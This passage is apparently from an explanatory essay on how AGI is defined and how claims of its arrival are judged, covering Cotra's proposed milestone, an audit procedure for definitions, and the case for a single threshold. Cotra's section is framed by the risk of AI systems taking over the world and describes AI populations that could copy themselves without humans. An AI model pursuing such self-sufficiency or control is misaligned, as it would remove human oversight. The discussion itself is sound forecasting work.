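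- **Ability isn't power.** What an AI system can do to the world depends on the access and authority that people give it. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control.
- **The lead would not last.** Knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly between countries, so being first would not give one country lasting dominance.

They also offer an explanation for why there are so many definitions. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have, but they have to define it by the properties of a system. Those effects are only loosely connected to the properties, since they also depend on how people use the system. So nobody can tell when a system is released whether it will transform the economy, and only later could people say that it was AGI in the sense they cared about.

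When they claimed that a declaration would have no consequences for business, the Microsoft clause was still in force, which was a large exception. But those consequences came from the contract and ended when the companies changed it. The argument about slow adoption is more open to dispute. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies are already trying hard to automate their own work. If she is right, hospitals and law firms might take decades to adopt AI while AI research changes within a few years. The change in research could matter a great deal even if most jobs stayed the same.

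Cotra also tries to avoid the term AGI, but she still uses milestones. She thinks that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" hide disagreements, and that forecasters should describe in detail the consequence they care about. Her work concerns the risk that AI systems take over the world, so one milestone she proposes is a "self-sufficient AI population". This would be a set of AI systems that, along with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their own hardware, mine quartz, manufacture chips and find new resources as old ones ran out. In January 2026 she thought such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

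People who say AGI already exists may well find that forecast absurd, and she counts this as an advantage because it reveals a real disagreement. Unlike Morris and colleagues, she also wants the milestone to depend on deployment, so an AI system that could run a chip factory doesn't count until it actually controls enough robots and factories. She expects companies to deploy such systems quickly, so anyone who expects a long delay disagrees with her on an important point.

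Cotra wants different milestones for different purposes. A government that waited for this one before protecting workers would act far too late, and she says safety measures shouldn't wait for it either. An employment ministry might watch for a system that does 80% of week-long office tasks as well as a median worker, and a bank might watch for one whose rate of serious failures is below 1 in 10,000.

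Aguilera Briones would keep the term AGI and improve how people judge claims about it. In his June 2026 proposal, he argues that institutions should put every definition through the same procedure when they face a claim that AGI has arrived. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort, and the procedure makes these choices explicit. It also scores each definition on five criteria for how well people could use it to settle a public claim. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the definition.

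The audit is useful for assessing the 2026 claims. Huang sells the processors that companies use to train AI, Brockman's company sells the model, and Andreessen invests in AI companies, so all three benefit if people believe AGI is here. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to have someone else apply the standard. The October 2025 clause would do well on verification because of its independent panel. It would do badly on openness because the companies never published the contractual definition, and in February 2026 they announced only that it was "unchanged". The procedure doesn't determine which definition to use, though, so two institutions could follow it faithfully and still adopt different ones.

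People who want to keep a single threshold have a good reply, which is that a threshold can be useful even if nothing special happens when someone crosses it. People don't suddenly mature when they turn eighteen, but a legal age of adulthood lets shops, courts and parents decide who counts as an adult without assessing each teenager. Laws and promises about AI also need a trigger. If there are many separate milestones instead of one public threshold, a company or government can more easily say that the one it promised to act on hasn't arrived yet.

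The reply works only if the threshold is as easy to check as a person's age, and AGI has never been that easy to check. The nearest equivalent would be a published set of tasks, a fixed pass mark, a human comparison group and a judge with no stake in the result, all chosen before anyone claims to have passed. Such a threshold would be arbitrary in places, as is setting adulthood at eighteen. The threshold would also have to serve one main purpose, because a pass mark low enough to give workers timely warning would be far too low for a bank deciding whether to let a system move money.
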